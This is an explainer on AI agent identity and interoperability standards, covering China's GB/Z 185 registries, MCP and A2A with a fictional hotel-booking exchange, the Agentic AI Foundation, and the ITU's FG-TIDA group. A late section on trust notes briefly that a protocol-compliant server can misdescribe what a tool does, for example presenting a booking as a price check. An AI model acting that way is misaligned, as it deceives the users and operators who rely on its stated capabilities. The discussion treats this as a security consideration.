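The ministry explains each stage in general terms. *Agent Collaboration Protocols Architecture for Internet of Agents* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a very similar system in more detail. Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications submitted this draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in January. It develops protocols that the group first set out in *ACPs* (2025).

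The ministry and the draft divide the system into five almost identical areas and describe the same three ways for agents to exchange messages, though neither mentions the other. The researchers also keep their code in an account named AIP-PUB, and SESEC calls the protocol in the national standards Agent Interconnection Protocols, or AIP. (This is not the *AIP* described earlier, which limits the authority that agents pass on.) The draft and the standards probably have a common origin, so the draft is a reasonable guide to details that the ministry leaves out, though the standards may differ on any particular field.

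Part 1 of the series, *General architecture*, sets out the five areas, which it calls domains. The user domain starts a task and receives the result, and the agent domain does the work. The management service domain issues and checks identities. The interconnection service domain keeps descriptions of agents, finds suitable agents and routes messages between them. The resource access domain provides tools and data. In the draft, the domains are areas of responsibility rather than separate networks, so one company could run several.

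Registration comes under Part 2, *Identity code*, and Part 3, *Identity management*. An agent must first pass verification by a registration service provider. The provider then opens an account for it, assigns it a code that no other agent has, and issues its credentials. In the draft, the code may contain:

- the registration centre that issued it
- the company that provides the agent
- serial numbers for the agent and for the particular copy of it that is running
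- a check code, which would presumably expose a mistyped or corrupted number.

Anyone can copy a code, so an agent uses its credential, a tamper-resistant certificate or token, to prove that it is the rightful holder. The registration provider can later update, suspend, reactivate or revoke the registration.

Part 4, *Agent description*, covers the information an agent provides about itself. In the draft, the description is a file, typically in the common data format JSON, that gives the agent's code, its abilities, its technical characteristics and the interfaces through which others can reach it. The agent submits this file to a management service, which checks that the required fields are present, reviews the file under its publication policy, publishes it and passes it to a search index.

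Part 5, *Agent discovery*, covers the search. In the draft, an agent with a task to delegate, called the Leader, works out which abilities it needs and sends them to the discovery service as a query. The service compares the query with the published descriptions and returns a ranked list of possible Partners. The Leader then chooses from the list and authenticates its choices before any work begins. Every discovery service should be able to search its own domain. It may also search other domains, but only those it has been configured to trust.

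Under Part 6, *Agent interaction*, agents can communicate in three ways. In peer-to-peer mode, the Leader keeps a separate connection to each Partner, so a hotel's agent would not see what an airline's agent had written. In group mode, messages go through a shared queue, and one message can reach several agents. Hybrid mode combines the two. The ministry requires agents to authenticate each other before communicating. For this the draft recommends TLS 1.3, the encryption protocol used by secure websites, with proof of identity from both agents; an ordinary website doesn't ask its visitors for a certificate.

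Part 7, *Agent tool invocation*, covers calls to outside tools. The agent looks up which tools are available and sends a request, and a tool service either runs the tool or passes the request on and returns the result. This is roughly what MCP does, and Parts 4 to 6 do much of what A2A does. The ministry acknowledges both protocols but argues that neither has general agreement or fully meets the industry's needs. Parts 2 and 3 add more to the existing protocols, because neither MCP nor A2A provides an official issuer of identities.

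The draft leaves the security of systems with several service providers to other proposals, so it is least developed in the area that international bookings would need most. The same operator can issue credentials, check them and deal with abuse within one company's domain, but somebody has to decide whose checks count when two domains are in different countries.

### Voluntary for now

Chinese organisations have begun to use the codes on a small scale. At a meeting in Beijing in July, organisers held the first ceremony for issuing them and reported more than 2,000 codes for agents in key industries, according to CCTV News's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026). That figure counts registrations, so it does not show how many of those agents have used their codes with another company's agent.

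*China Launches First National Standard Pilot for AI Agent Interoperability*, on the aggregator Daily News, lists 18 organisations behind a pilot of the finished standards, including the ride-hailing company Didi, the computer maker Lenovo and Meituan. If the list is right, Meituan's involvement is notable, given how closed its services were in March.

The whole series is voluntary under its GB/Z label, but SAC plans to make the identity-code standards mandatory once pilot organisations have tested them and reported back. SAC calls this method agile standardization. In fast-moving fields, it issues guidance first to build agreement and show companies early where the limits of compliance will be. SESEC warns European companies that every agent operating in China may soon need a Chinese-style identifier, a requirement that would also apply to American companies' agents.

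The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) has ordered work on another mandatory standard, which will set basic security requirements for agent applications. It is one of 29 mandatory standards covered by the agency's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026). SAC also wants standards for auditing agents and for trade between them, but has not said whether those will be mandatory.

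China is also promoting the series abroad. An English translation came out at the World AI Conference in July, and CCTV News reports plans to publish Russian and Arabic versions and promote the series in South-East Asia. SESEC thinks China will very likely develop its protocols at home and then propose them to the ITU and other international standards bodies.

Chinese engineers are already proposing related designs at the IETF. *Multi-agent Collaboration Protocol Suite* (2026), an Internet-Draft by engineers from China Telecom and three other Chinese organisations, proposes "agent gateways" that would register agents, authenticate them and manage information about their abilities. A telecoms company could run such gateways, which would give it the kind of role that Bo Zhaoyi's remarks at Wuzhen implied for network operators. Internet-Drafts have no official standing and lapse after six months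 unless renewed or replaced.

### The registry launched at Wuzhen

According to Science and Technology Daily, the platform that opened at the 4 November forum on agents is meant to issue identity codes, look up agents across domains and support trusted communication between them. The newspaper gives no other details, such as who operates the platform, what a record contains or whether foreign agents can register. The platform may belong to one of three earlier Chinese systems, or it may be a fourth.

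| System | Organisations behind it | Basis of an agent's identity | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB/Z 185 identity codes | China Electronics Standardization Institute and its partners | A code and credential from a registration provider | More than 2,000 codes by July 2026 |
| Agent identifier and identity network | CAICT | A registered identifier | Trial operation, open to applicants in October 2026 |
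| Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI) | CNNIC, Alibaba Cloud and others | A domain name and two certificates | Available through Alibaba Cloud in October 2026 |
| Wuzhen registration and resolution platform | Not named at the launch | An identity code | Launched on 4 November 2026 |

The second system comes from CAICT, a backer of the Self-Discipline Convention. The Securities Times's *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入* (2026) reports that it works through centres in cities including Beijing and Xiamen. It registers identifiers, checks identities, finds agents' addresses and searches for abilities. These functions are the closest to those announced at Wuzhen, so CAICT is a plausible operator of the new platform, though nothing published confirms it.

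ATI has the most detailed public design. Its backers include CNNIC, which manages China's .cn domain names, and research institutes of the three big state telecoms companies. According to IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026), ATI reuses the domain name system and existing security certificates, and adds a transparency log, a record of registrations that nobody can alter without detection.

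*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) describes how ATI works and reports a test on Alibaba Cloud's platform for Qwen agents. To register, the agent's software creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps one secret and sends the other to the registry, along with the agent's existing identifier and details about the agent. The agent can later use the secret key to prove that it is the one in the record.

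A lookup begins with the Agent Root, a central service that keeps a catalogue of trusted registries. A second service, the Agent Resolver, copies this catalogue. When an agent sends a query, the resolver searches its own indexes by identity or ability and returns the matching agents. Each result includes the addresses where the agent accepts requests, the protocols it supports, "cards" describing its abilities and trustworthiness, information about its certificates and domain name, and references to the transparency log.

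This is a plausible model for cross-domain lookup on the Wuzhen platform too. Two registries would not have to merge or use the same kind of code, as long as a common catalogue listed both. The difficult decision is who may add or remove registries.

ATI's backers promise that an agent registered once can be found and verified worldwide. A US hotel chain could meet most of the requirements. Alibaba Cloud, which offers registration as a commercial service, requires applicants to control a domain name and have a server certificate, which can come from a public certificate authority, according to its *Register your first agent*. Applicants must also pass an identity check before registering the agent. Alibaba Cloud's *My agents* says that they must register through its website and cannot automate the process with software. The identity check is the step most likely to stop a foreign company,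 if the service accepts only Chinese identity or business documents.

### Booking the hotel from Hangzhou

The Chinese half of the hotel booking fits these systems fairly well. Before the traveller types anything, the company that makes the agent registers it under GB/Z 185 and receives a code and a credential for it. It also publishes a description of the agent's ability to search for and book hotels.

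When the request arrives, the agent becomes the Leader and asks a discovery service for hotels that meet the traveller's needs. It will find Chinese hotels and booking sites that have published descriptions. The US chain will appear only if it has registered in China or the Chinese service trusts a foreign registry that lists it. Otherwise, the agent may still reach the chain through an ordinary web address, but without the Chinese registry's assurance that it has found the real hotel.

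If the hotel does appear, the two agents must authenticate each other. The hotel's system receives a Chinese credential and must check that it is genuine and still valid. In the Beijing researchers' design, the system can query a verification service, which checks the credential's issuer, expiry date and current status. The hotel can rely on the result only if it trusts the service.

The traveller's limit of $400 is less secure. Under GB/Z 185, an agent's credentials determine which services it may use. The draft allows the user to supply authorization and a credential to carry it, but it defines no field for a price, a date or a limit on passing authority to another agent. The Chinese company could enforce the $400 limit itself, as Ant's payment gateway does, or the two companies could agree on their own format. Until SAC produces its standards on auditing and trading, the payment and the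 final record of who did what will also depend on such private arrangements.

### Who can switch an agent off

The main objection to a state-run register is that it lets the government control every agent in it. Agents that follow GB/Z 185 must authenticate each other before they interact, so if a registration provider suspends one agent's credential, all the others should refuse to deal with it. In the Beijing researchers' design, the operator can also withdraw an agent's description, which leaves the agent running but hard to find. The operator can also remove a foreign registry from its list of trusted domains. Agents may export logs for purposes that include "policy enforcement".

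A state body with these powers could use them to fight fraud, but also to shut down an agent that helps people read news the government blocks, or to learn which companies' agents a person relies on.

China already has a state identity service for people. Six government bodies led by the Ministry of Public Security issued the rules for it, *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025). A person receives a number and an electronic certificate, which they can use to prove their identity to a website without giving it their name in plain text. The website gets less information about its users, but the state platform can still connect each number to a person. A register of agents could work in much the same way. A hotel would see only a code, but the registry could link that code to whoever is behind the agent.

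The case for a register is that, without one, it is hard to hold an agent's maker responsible. The banks that objected to ByteDance's phone could not tell its agent from the customer. In another IETF draft, *Agent Identity Registry System*, Drake (2026) makes a similar case without mentioning China. Drake argues that internet identity systems are built on the assumption that a human is acting, and that unless agents have lasting, verifiable identities, one operator can pose as thousands of them. A hotel chain that has lost money to fake bookings would want the agent behind them to stop working everywhere, which requires someone with the power to revoke its identity.

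This is a good argument for having registries, but it doesn't show that the state must run them or that there should be only one. Drake proposes a federation of registries. *A Survey of AI Agent Registry Solutions* finds that US protocols differ, with MCP using a central registry and A2A letting companies publish descriptions of their agents on their own sites.

*AWiki* (Chang, 2026) proposes a less centralised Chinese system based on decentralized identifiers, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard. The holder of an identifier can prove control of it with a secret key, without a central register. But the key does not prove the holder's legal name, so the hotel could be sure that it was dealing with the same agent as last week and still not know whom to sue.

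Technical design can limit, but not remove, the power of whoever runs a register. The Beijing researchers would allow an independent third party to check credentials, so that the issuer is not the only judge of whether they are valid. ATI's transparency log should make it hard to change an old registration unnoticed, but it cannot stop an official from ordering a suspension.

How serious the objection is in China depends mainly on whether codes become compulsory. For now, a company that distrusts the registry can stay out, though it will find fewer partners. If agents come to need a code to operate in China, staying out will mean leaving the market. Before that happens, companies will need to know who can revoke a code, on what grounds, and how to appeal. The ministry's explanation lists suspension and revocation among a provider's functions but covers none of these questions. Publishing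 clear answers and allowing appeals to someone other than the registry would reassure foreign companies more than another layer of encryption would.

The internet's domain names have raised the same problem for decades. A computer finds a website by starting at a single root, which points it to the registry for .com, .cn or another ending, and then to the site's own record. ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, coordinates the root, and the US Commerce Department oversaw that work until 2016. Below the root, each country can set its own conditions. In China, registries need an operating licence and must follow real-name rules for registrants, and CNNIC's *Cloud Registry Solution* (2026) advertises advice on both.

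Governments outside China also use domain names to control websites. In 2021 the US Justice Department seized the .com address of Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster, but the site stayed online at its .ir address, under Iran's own domain. Browsers everywhere can look up both addresses because the domain name system has a shared root directory that lists .com and .ir. Agents have no agreed root, so if a Chinese registry removed a US hotel's agent, registering it again in the US would help only if Chinese agents could still look it up there.

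China's government has started to plan for the two kinds of register together. The July 2026 guidance *关于推动互联网基础资源高质量发展的指导意见* treats domain names and other network identifiers as basic internet resources and calls for research into networks of agents. But an agent register would reach further than a domain name register. A person can visit a hotel's website without owning a domain name, but under GB/Z 185 the visiting agent needs an identity too. If the Chinese company's agent lost its registration, the traveller could not use it to book with any hotel that followed the standard.

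## The open protocols that began in US companies

A hotel chain can start using MCP or A2A without registering with anybody. Both specifications are public, the code is free, and neither protocol has an office that issues or revokes identities. This makes them easier to adopt than China's GB/Z 185 system, but it leaves each company to decide for itself whose agents to trust.

### How MCP connects an agent to its tools

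Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application the person uses, such as a travel app, and it manages the AI model. A server is a program that offers a service, such as a calendar or a hotel's list of free rooms. For each server, the host creates a client, a component that communicates only with that server. The host keeps the whole conversation and gives each server only what it needs, so a calendar server should receive the month of a trip but not the $400 limit.

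Until July 2026, every MCP connection began with a handshake in which the client and server agreed on a protocol version and opened a session. The current version, dated 28 July 2026, has no handshake or session. Instead, each request includes its protocol version and the features the client supports. A client may first send a `server/discover` request, and the server must reply with its supported versions and capabilities. If a request uses a version the server doesn't support, the server returns an error listing the versions it does, and the client can try again.

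MCP's maintainers made this change because developers wanted their servers to be more reliable at scale (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A large service runs many copies of the same server, and any copy can now answer any request without a shared record of earlier ones. But the change also broke compatibility. According to Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026), a client and a server cannot work together if one follows only the new rules and the other only the old ones. Two companies that support MCP can therefore be unable to connect unless one supports both sets of rules. The maintainers now normally allow at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it, which gives companies time to prepare.

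Most MCP traffic consists of finding and calling tools. The client sends `tools/list`, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema that defines its inputs. The AI model uses the descriptions to pick a tool. The client then sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and inputs, and the server returns text, images or structured data.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) also covers calls that the server cannot finish alone. If a hotel's server needs the guest's choice of one or two beds, it returns a result marked "input required" with the question, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. If the model submits a check-in date that has already passed, the server returns an error message that the model can use to correct the date.

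Without sessions, a server that needs to keep information between calls must give it a label. A tool that holds a room for ten minutes could return the label "hold_52", which the model then includes when it calls the tool that confirms the booking. The server should check the caller's permission each time, because a caller who knows the label may not have a right to the room.

### Getting permission from an MCP server

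Authorization is optional in MCP. A server that publishes train times can answer anyone, but one that takes bookings would normally use the procedure in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), which builds on OAuth:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and points to a document that names its authorization server, the service that issues tokens.
2. The client identifies itself to the authorization server, preferably by giving a web address where its maker publishes a description of it.
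3. The client opens a browser page on which the user approves the access.
4. The authorization server sends a code back through the browser. The client checks that the code came from the server it expected, if the reply includes that information, and exchanges the code for a token.
5. The client attaches the token to every request, and the MCP server checks that the token is valid and meant for that server.

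A token can have a limited scope, such as permission to see room rates but not to reserve a room. If the agent tries to reserve one, the server rejects the request and specifies the missing scope. The client can then prompt the user for wider permission.

The second step helps companies that have never dealt with each other. A US authorization server can fetch the description of a Chinese company's client from the company's own domain, without a contract or common registry. This shows which domain the client belongs to, but the server's operator still has to decide whether to trust the client. MCP also allows advance registration and an older form of automatic registration that the maintainers are phasing out.

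An MCP server must not pass on the token it receives. This prevents a poorly built server from spreading a user's credentials, but it also means a traveller's permission cannot pass automatically from one agent to the next. Each further service needs its own token, and the procedure above doesn't define how that token should show what the traveller originally agreed to.

### How A2A hands work to another agent

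Google released the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol on 9 April 2025 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation (Bhagwat, 2026, *What is the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol?*). The protocol treats the other agent as opaque. The traveller's agent can see only what the hotel's agent offers to do and how the work is going, not its model, tools, memory or plans.

A guide from the Agentic AI Foundation explains version 1.0 of the protocol through four objects. The Agent Card is a file listing an agent's name, abilities and address, and the proof of identity it requires from callers. A Task is a single job with its own identifier, state and history. A Message carries text, files, links or structured data. An Artifact is the task's output, such as a booking confirmation.

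A company publishes its Agent Card at a standard location on its website, so any agent that knows the company's domain can find it. The card can list several technical ways to connect, in order of preference. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes JSON-RPC, the request format that MCP also uses, and ordinary web requests among these options. But an agent that doesn't yet know which hotels exist also needs a search engine or a directory. China's discovery services are meant to help with that search, at least for the agents registered with them.

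A task has eight possible states. It can be submitted, working, or paused because the other agent needs more input or further authentication. It ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. The traveller's agent might retry a booking that failed because of a fault, but it should look elsewhere if the hotel rejected the booking.

The traveller's agent can follow a task by checking its status from time to time, keeping a connection open for updates, or giving the hotel's agent an address for notices. Notices work best for slow tasks, such as a group booking that a human manager must approve.

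### The hotel booking, message by message

Suppose the traveller in Hangzhou asks for a room in Chicago for a weekend in March when they are free, for at most $400 in total, and the hotel chain has a booking agent that uses A2A. The messages below are fictional and omit most of the technical fields.

The traveller's agent first needs the dates. It asks the calendar's MCP server for a list of tools and calls one of them:

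```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "find_free_weekend",
            "arguments": {"month": "2027-03"}}}
```

The calendar returns 12 to 14 March. The next party is another company's agent, so the traveller's agent switches to A2A. It fetches the hotel's Agent Card, which lists room booking as a skill and asks for an OAuth token. Once it has the token, it sends its request:

```json
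{"method": "SendMessage",
 "params": {"message": {"parts": [
   {"text": "Book one room in Chicago, 12 to 14 March 2027."},
   {"data": {"max_total": 400, "currency": "USD"}}]}}}
```

The hotel's agent opens a task, numbers it 88 and sets its state to working. To find a room it needs the chain's reservation system, which is a tool, so it uses MCP inside the hotel's own network:

```json
{"method": "tools/call",
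 "params": {"name": "search_rooms",
            "arguments": {"check_in": "2027-03-12",
                          "nights": 2,
                          "max_total_usd": 400}}}
```

The reservation system returns two offers. The traveller's agent sees neither this call nor the system behind it, only the A2A reply from the hotel's agent:

```json
{"task": {"id": "task-88",
          "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED",
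                     "message": {"parts": [
   {"text": "$356 non-refundable or $392 refundable?"}]}}}}
```

The traveller's agent can choose for itself or ask its user. It sends another A2A message that cites task 88 and picks the refundable room. The hotel's agent makes the reservation through MCP, sets the task to completed and returns an artifact over A2A:

```json
{"artifacts": [{"parts": [
   {"data": {"confirmation": "HX4471",
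             "total_usd": 392}}]}]}
```

Finally, the traveller's agent uses MCP once more to enter the trip in the calendar.

A2A thus covers only communication between the two companies, and either can replace its internal tools without telling the other. But A2A doesn't define terms for hotel bookings, so the hotel's agent had to work out that `max_total`, a field name chosen by the Chinese company, referred to the whole stay. A language model will usually get this right, but an agreed travel format would be safer. The companies also need a separate arrangement for payment.

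The chain could skip A2A and offer `search_rooms` and `reserve_room` to outsiders as MCP tools. That would probably be simpler for booking a single room at a listed price. MCP also now covers more of what A2A does. A server can ask questions in the middle of a call, and it can use Tasks, an optional extension contributed by Amazon, for work that takes a long time. A2A makes more sense when the hotel wants to negotiate, or to keep its tools and procedures private.

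### From company projects to a foundation

Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. Goose, a framework from the payments company Block for building agent workflows, and AGENTS.md, OpenAI's format for instructing coding agents, joined at the same time. Campus Technology's *Newly Launched Agentic AI Foundation Brings Together Tech Giants* (2025) reported that more than 10,000 servers had adopted MCP by then. A2A had entered the Linux Foundation separately, but by October 2026 it was also an Agentic AI Foundation project.

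The foundation is a directed fund under the Linux Foundation, according to OpenAI. A directed fund is a pool of members' money with its own purpose and governance inside an existing non-profit. The eight platinum members, all American, are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon's David Nalley chairs the board.

The board handles money, membership and the admission of projects, while each project's maintainers decide what goes into its specification. Anyone can propose a change to MCP in writing, but a maintainer must sponsor it. David Soria Parra of Anthropic, one of MCP's two inventors, is still its lead maintainer. Manik Surtani, the foundation's chief technology officer, says the foundation's job is to provide shared standards "with no single company controlling the outcome". That is a fair description of the legal arrangement,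 but Anthropic probably still has more influence over MCP than any other company.

On 22 October 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced four more projects, which brought its total to ten:

- **Agent Skills**, from Anthropic, is a format for packaging instructions, scripts and other files that an agent loads when it needs them. A hotel chain could package its rules for group bookings and use them with agents from different makers.
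- **Open Responses**, from OpenAI, is a common format for communication between an application and an AI model. It covers requests, outputs and the events a model sends as it produces an answer.
- **OpenEnv**, from the AI company Hugging Face, is a framework for building the simulated environments in which developers train and test agents.
- **OpenSandbox**, from Alibaba, runs agents and the code they write in isolated environments. It includes a protocol for starting and stopping these environments and for executing code in them.

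The People's Daily Online article from Wuzhen in which Comparin called for cooperation cites Open Responses and OpenSandbox as examples of common technical rules. Neither connects one company's agent to another's. Open Responses could still matter for trade between the two countries, because a developer who uses it could replace an American model with a Chinese one, or the reverse, with little new code. OpenSandbox could limit the damage if an agent runs faulty or malicious code. A2A is a much better example of common rules for agents that have to deal with each other.

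### How far Chinese companies take part

Chinese companies have joined the foundation steadily, but below the top level. Huawei and Lenovo were among 18 companies that became gold members in February 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Alibaba followed in August as one of 57 new members (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Ant Group followed in October, when the list of members also included Shanghai Droi Technology at the silver level and the Chinese University of Hong Kong as an associate (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The foundation then had 305 members. Even if others among them are Chinese, Chinese organizations make up a small share of the membership compared with China's place in the AI industry.

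Use is harder to measure. MCP's main software kits get almost half a billion downloads a month, but the maintainers give no figures by country. Automated systems download the same kit repeatedly, so the number of developers must be far lower. Two large Chinese products, Gaode and Feishu, use MCP, but two examples don't show how common it is.

Chinese companies have less say over the protocols than over the foundation's newer projects. OpenSandbox came from Alibaba, and Xiaobin Xu, who heads development infrastructure there, said the company didn't want its future to depend on a single firm. Ant says it will contribute its experience with agent communication and user-authorised tasks. But the maintainers' announcement of the July version of MCP quoted supporters from companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare, and apparently nobody from a Chinese company. That is only a rough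 sign of influence, since an engineer can shape a specification without appearing in the announcement.

The platinum places are full, so a Chinese company cannot currently buy a guaranteed seat on the board. Beijing can therefore reasonably argue that open-source protocols aren't neutral just because anyone can use them. The argument is weaker for the technical work, where a company can propose changes without a board seat. It would be much stronger if the maintainers repeatedly rejected sound proposals from Chinese engineers.

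Alibaba and Ant don't have to choose between Chinese and US projects. Alibaba backs both the ATI registry in China and the foundation in the US, and an ATI record lists the protocols an agent supports. A Chinese agent could therefore have a Chinese identity and still exchange A2A messages with a US hotel. This arrangement looks more realistic than a single system for everything, because it would require agreement only on which identities the hotel accepts.

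### Agent Network Protocol, W3C and the IETF

China also has open protocols outside its national standards. The best known is probably Agent Network Protocol (ANP), an open-source project started by Gaowei Chang, who also proposed AWiki. ANP puts much more emphasis on identity than MCP or A2A does. Like AWiki, it uses decentralized identifiers. Each identifier leads to a file on the owner's web domain, which a service dealing with the agent can use to check the agent's signature and confirm which domain it belongs to.

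ANP also lets agents that lack a common message format discuss in ordinary language which format to use, and then generate the code to handle it. This could save engineers a lot of work when two companies first connect their agents. But nobody has tested the new code before it handles a real booking, and an auditor would find it hard to certify a format that two agents had just invented. Under A2A, companies agree on more in advance, which makes the protocol's behaviour easier to check. A2A also has far better-known corporate backers.

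Chang and other developers have taken their ideas to a community group on agent protocols at W3C, which publishes many of the web's standards. Anyone can join such a group, but its reports are not W3C standards. Engineers from Google and Microsoft have used another W3C community group to develop WebMCP, which would let a web page offer tools to an agent in the visitor's browser. For example, a hotel's page could offer a room search as a tool, so the agent would not have to work out which buttons to press.

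The IETF has so far influenced agents mostly through its older work. MCP's authorization procedure relies on several IETF documents on OAuth, including one that ties a token to a particular server and another that helps a client detect a reply from the wrong issuer. The drafts on agents from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and from China Telecom are newer and do not have the same standing. Their backers must persuade engineers from other companies and countries to support them before they can become IETF standards.

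The standards bodies are still working out who is doing what. In a June letter, *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026), the ITU's security experts in ITU-T Study Group 17 asked the IETF for its plans on agents and for a table matching the IETF's work to the group's own. They also proposed working together on a common way to identify agents and people.

### What a bridge loses

A company can connect two protocols with a bridge, a program that receives a message in one format and forwards it in another. The simplest bridge between MCP and A2A presents an agent as a single tool. The traveller's agent would call the hotel's agent as an MCP tool named `book_room`, and the bridge would turn each call into an A2A task. One of the foundation's projects, agentgateway, already handles traffic in both protocols.

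The bridge loses some meaning when it translates between the protocols. MCP can represent a task that pauses for input, but an ordinary tool call has no separate results for "failed" and "rejected". The bridge would report both as errors, and the traveller's agent might keep retrying a hotel that has refused the booking. In the other direction, an MCP schema can require a number in a field named `max_total_usd`. If the bridge turns that field into a sentence for an A2A agent, the receiving model has to interpret the sentence and could misread the limit.

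The traveller's identity is harder to pass between the companies than the booking details. Because the bridge sits between them, the hotel authenticates the bridge, not the traveller's agent. An MCP server is not allowed to pass on the token it received, so the bridge must get a new one, and the hotel has to rely on the bridge to identify who is behind the request. To check this itself, the hotel would need a separate signed record from the traveller's side.

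A bridge to GB/Z 185 would face the same problem. The Chinese system and A2A both describe agents in structured files, so names, skills and addresses should be fairly easy to convert, but a Chinese identity code has no standard place in an Agent Card. Engineers could add it as an extension, which both MCP and A2A allow, but an American hotel that doesn't support the extension couldn't use the code. Under MCP's rules, when only one side supports an extension, that side must either continue without it or reject the request. If Chinese law comes to require the code, the Chinese side may not be able to continue without it.

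### The US government's role

NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, run by the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, leaves the writing of agent protocols to industry and isn't developing a rival to MCP or A2A. The initiative also aims to give the US a leading role in international standards bodies, support open-source protocols and research agents' security and identity.

By the end of June, China had published a complete series of guidance documents, while NIST's identity project was still at the draft stage. This comparison somewhat overstates China's lead, because American companies had already released working protocols and NIST didn't need to supply them. But MCP and A2A need the most help with identity, and the first round of NIST's project covers only agents inside an enterprise.

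In October 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, joined the Agentic AI Foundation as an associate member, alongside universities, non-profits and research laboratories. Ant Group joined in the same quarter. Alibaba, Huawei and Lenovo are also members, so engineers from both countries can discuss technical problems there without a treaty or a summit. Membership doesn't commit NIST to adopting the foundation's protocols or accepting identities issued in China.

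### Honest, competent and permitted

An agent can comply fully with a protocol and still give false information. An MCP server can report any name it likes, and Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) warns clients not to rely on that name for security decisions. A server could also describe a tool as a price check when calling it actually makes a booking. Under the protocol, clients should distrust a server's claims about its tools unless they already trust the server. The protocol's draft overview states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", so it leaves consent, access controls and privacy to each application's developers.

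In November 2026, the Linux Foundation took in a project named Agent Name Service, which aims to give agents verifiable identities and make them easier to find. The traveller's agent could use such a service to check that it had reached the real hotel chain and not an impostor, but not to check that the chain had the room it advertised.

Competence is a different problem, because a schema can ensure that a price is a number but not that it is correct, and an honest hotel agent can mark a task as completed after booking the wrong weekend. MCP recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, and that applications show the inputs before sending them. This would catch many mistakes if people read what they approve, but a traveller who uses an agent to save time may well click "yes" without looking.

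A token shows that the hotel's authorization server has granted access, but not that Chinese rules allow the company to send the guest's name abroad or that US rules allow the hotel chain to deal with that company. If either government forbids the exchange, the companies must block it even if every message is valid.

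## The ITU group on trust and identity for agents

A US hotel chain that uses A2A can check that a visiting agent's token is valid, but it can't trace how a traveller's permission passed through several companies' agents before it reached the hotel. In June 2026 the ITU created the Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI (FG-TIDA) to study this and similar problems.

### How the group began and who leads it

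FG-TIDA belongs to the ITU's security group, Study Group 17, which approved it at a meeting in Geneva from 1 to 10 June. ITU's *Executive Summary* (2026) of that meeting lists Comparin, of the French firm Thales, as chair and Liangliang Zhang of Huawei as vice-chair. When the ITU (2026) announced the group on 9 July, at its AI for Good summit in Geneva, it named Amir Banifatemi as Comparin's co-chair and didn't mention Zhang. The ITU promised a larger leadership team within weeks, but no full list is known, so it is unclear whether Zhang is still vice-chair.

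Comparin said at the launch that the world needs common foundations to establish who agents are, when people can trust them and how people stay in control. Banifatemi distinguished identity, or who is acting, from trustworthiness, or how that actor is likely to behave. Wu Hequan relied on the same distinction at Wuzhen four months later, when he objected that regulators cannot approve an agent once and assume it will stay the same.

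Comparin is a standardization expert in Thales's cybersecurity and digital identity business, according to Afero, a Californian company that sells security technology for connected devices. Thales makes passports, identity cards and encryption equipment, so it could profit from rules that require agents to carry strong credentials. Such interests are normal in standards work because companies employ most of the experts, but they are a reason to want browser makers, hotels and banks to take part as well.

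Afero is one US member, and its head of international standards, Bret Jordan, chairs a working party in Study Group 17. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs the study group, works for the European arm of the US chipmaker Broadcom, according to an ITU workshop programme. In July the study group invited the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used log-in standards, to take part in FG-TIDA (ITU-T Study Group 17's *LS on the SG17 Agentic AI security and trust standardization programme* (2026)). Engineers from Anthropic, Google or Alibaba could join too, because the ITU admits anyone from a member country free of charge.

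The ITU planned the first meeting for Paris in November 2026, but Afero later gave the date as early December. As of 5 December, no account of the meeting is known. Comparin's group had therefore probably not met when she spoke at Wuzhen on 3 November. The second meeting is due in Geneva on 19 January 2027, the day before Study Group 17 begins its plenary there.

### What the group may study

In the terms of reference, the ITU defines the subject as "trust management and interoperable digital identity infrastructure for humans and for agentic AI", including AI in robots. It also puts three topics out of bounds:

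- agent protocols
- AI governance
- digital ID and its content, which the ITU regards as a national matter.

The group must also avoid duplicating the work of the ITU's study groups and other focus groups. Its chair and Taddei settle unclear cases one by one.

According to one newspaper account, Comparin's suggestion at Wuzhen covered both protocols and safeguards. Her group can contribute to the safeguards, but the ban on protocols means it can't write a rival to MCP or A2A, or revise China's protocols.

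The boundary is not sharp. The planned results include designs for agent discovery and interoperability between different systems, and a list of possible projects mentions the protocols needed to enforce decisions about trust. The most workable reading is that FG-TIDA may decide what information a protocol has to carry but not the form of the messages. For example, it could recommend that every booking request include proof of who set the spending limit, and the maintainers of A2A and the drafters of GB/Z 185 would each decide where to put that proof.

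That would still be useful, because if both sides agreed on what a spending limit must contain, a bridge between their systems could convert it without guesswork. The group also plans to produce common definitions, criteria for testing agents, and a roadmap of missing standards. When it finds a gap, it must consider early on which organisation should fill it, and that need not be the ITU.

### The layers of an identity

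The ITU attached a list of possible projects to the terms of reference. The projects are examples that members may propose, so the group may drop some of them.

One project is an "identity stack", which describes the separate functions that people tend to group together as identity. The ITU names attestation, identification, authentication, authorization, delegation and agent discovery. Attestation means evidence about the agent's state, for instance that it is running the software its maker released.

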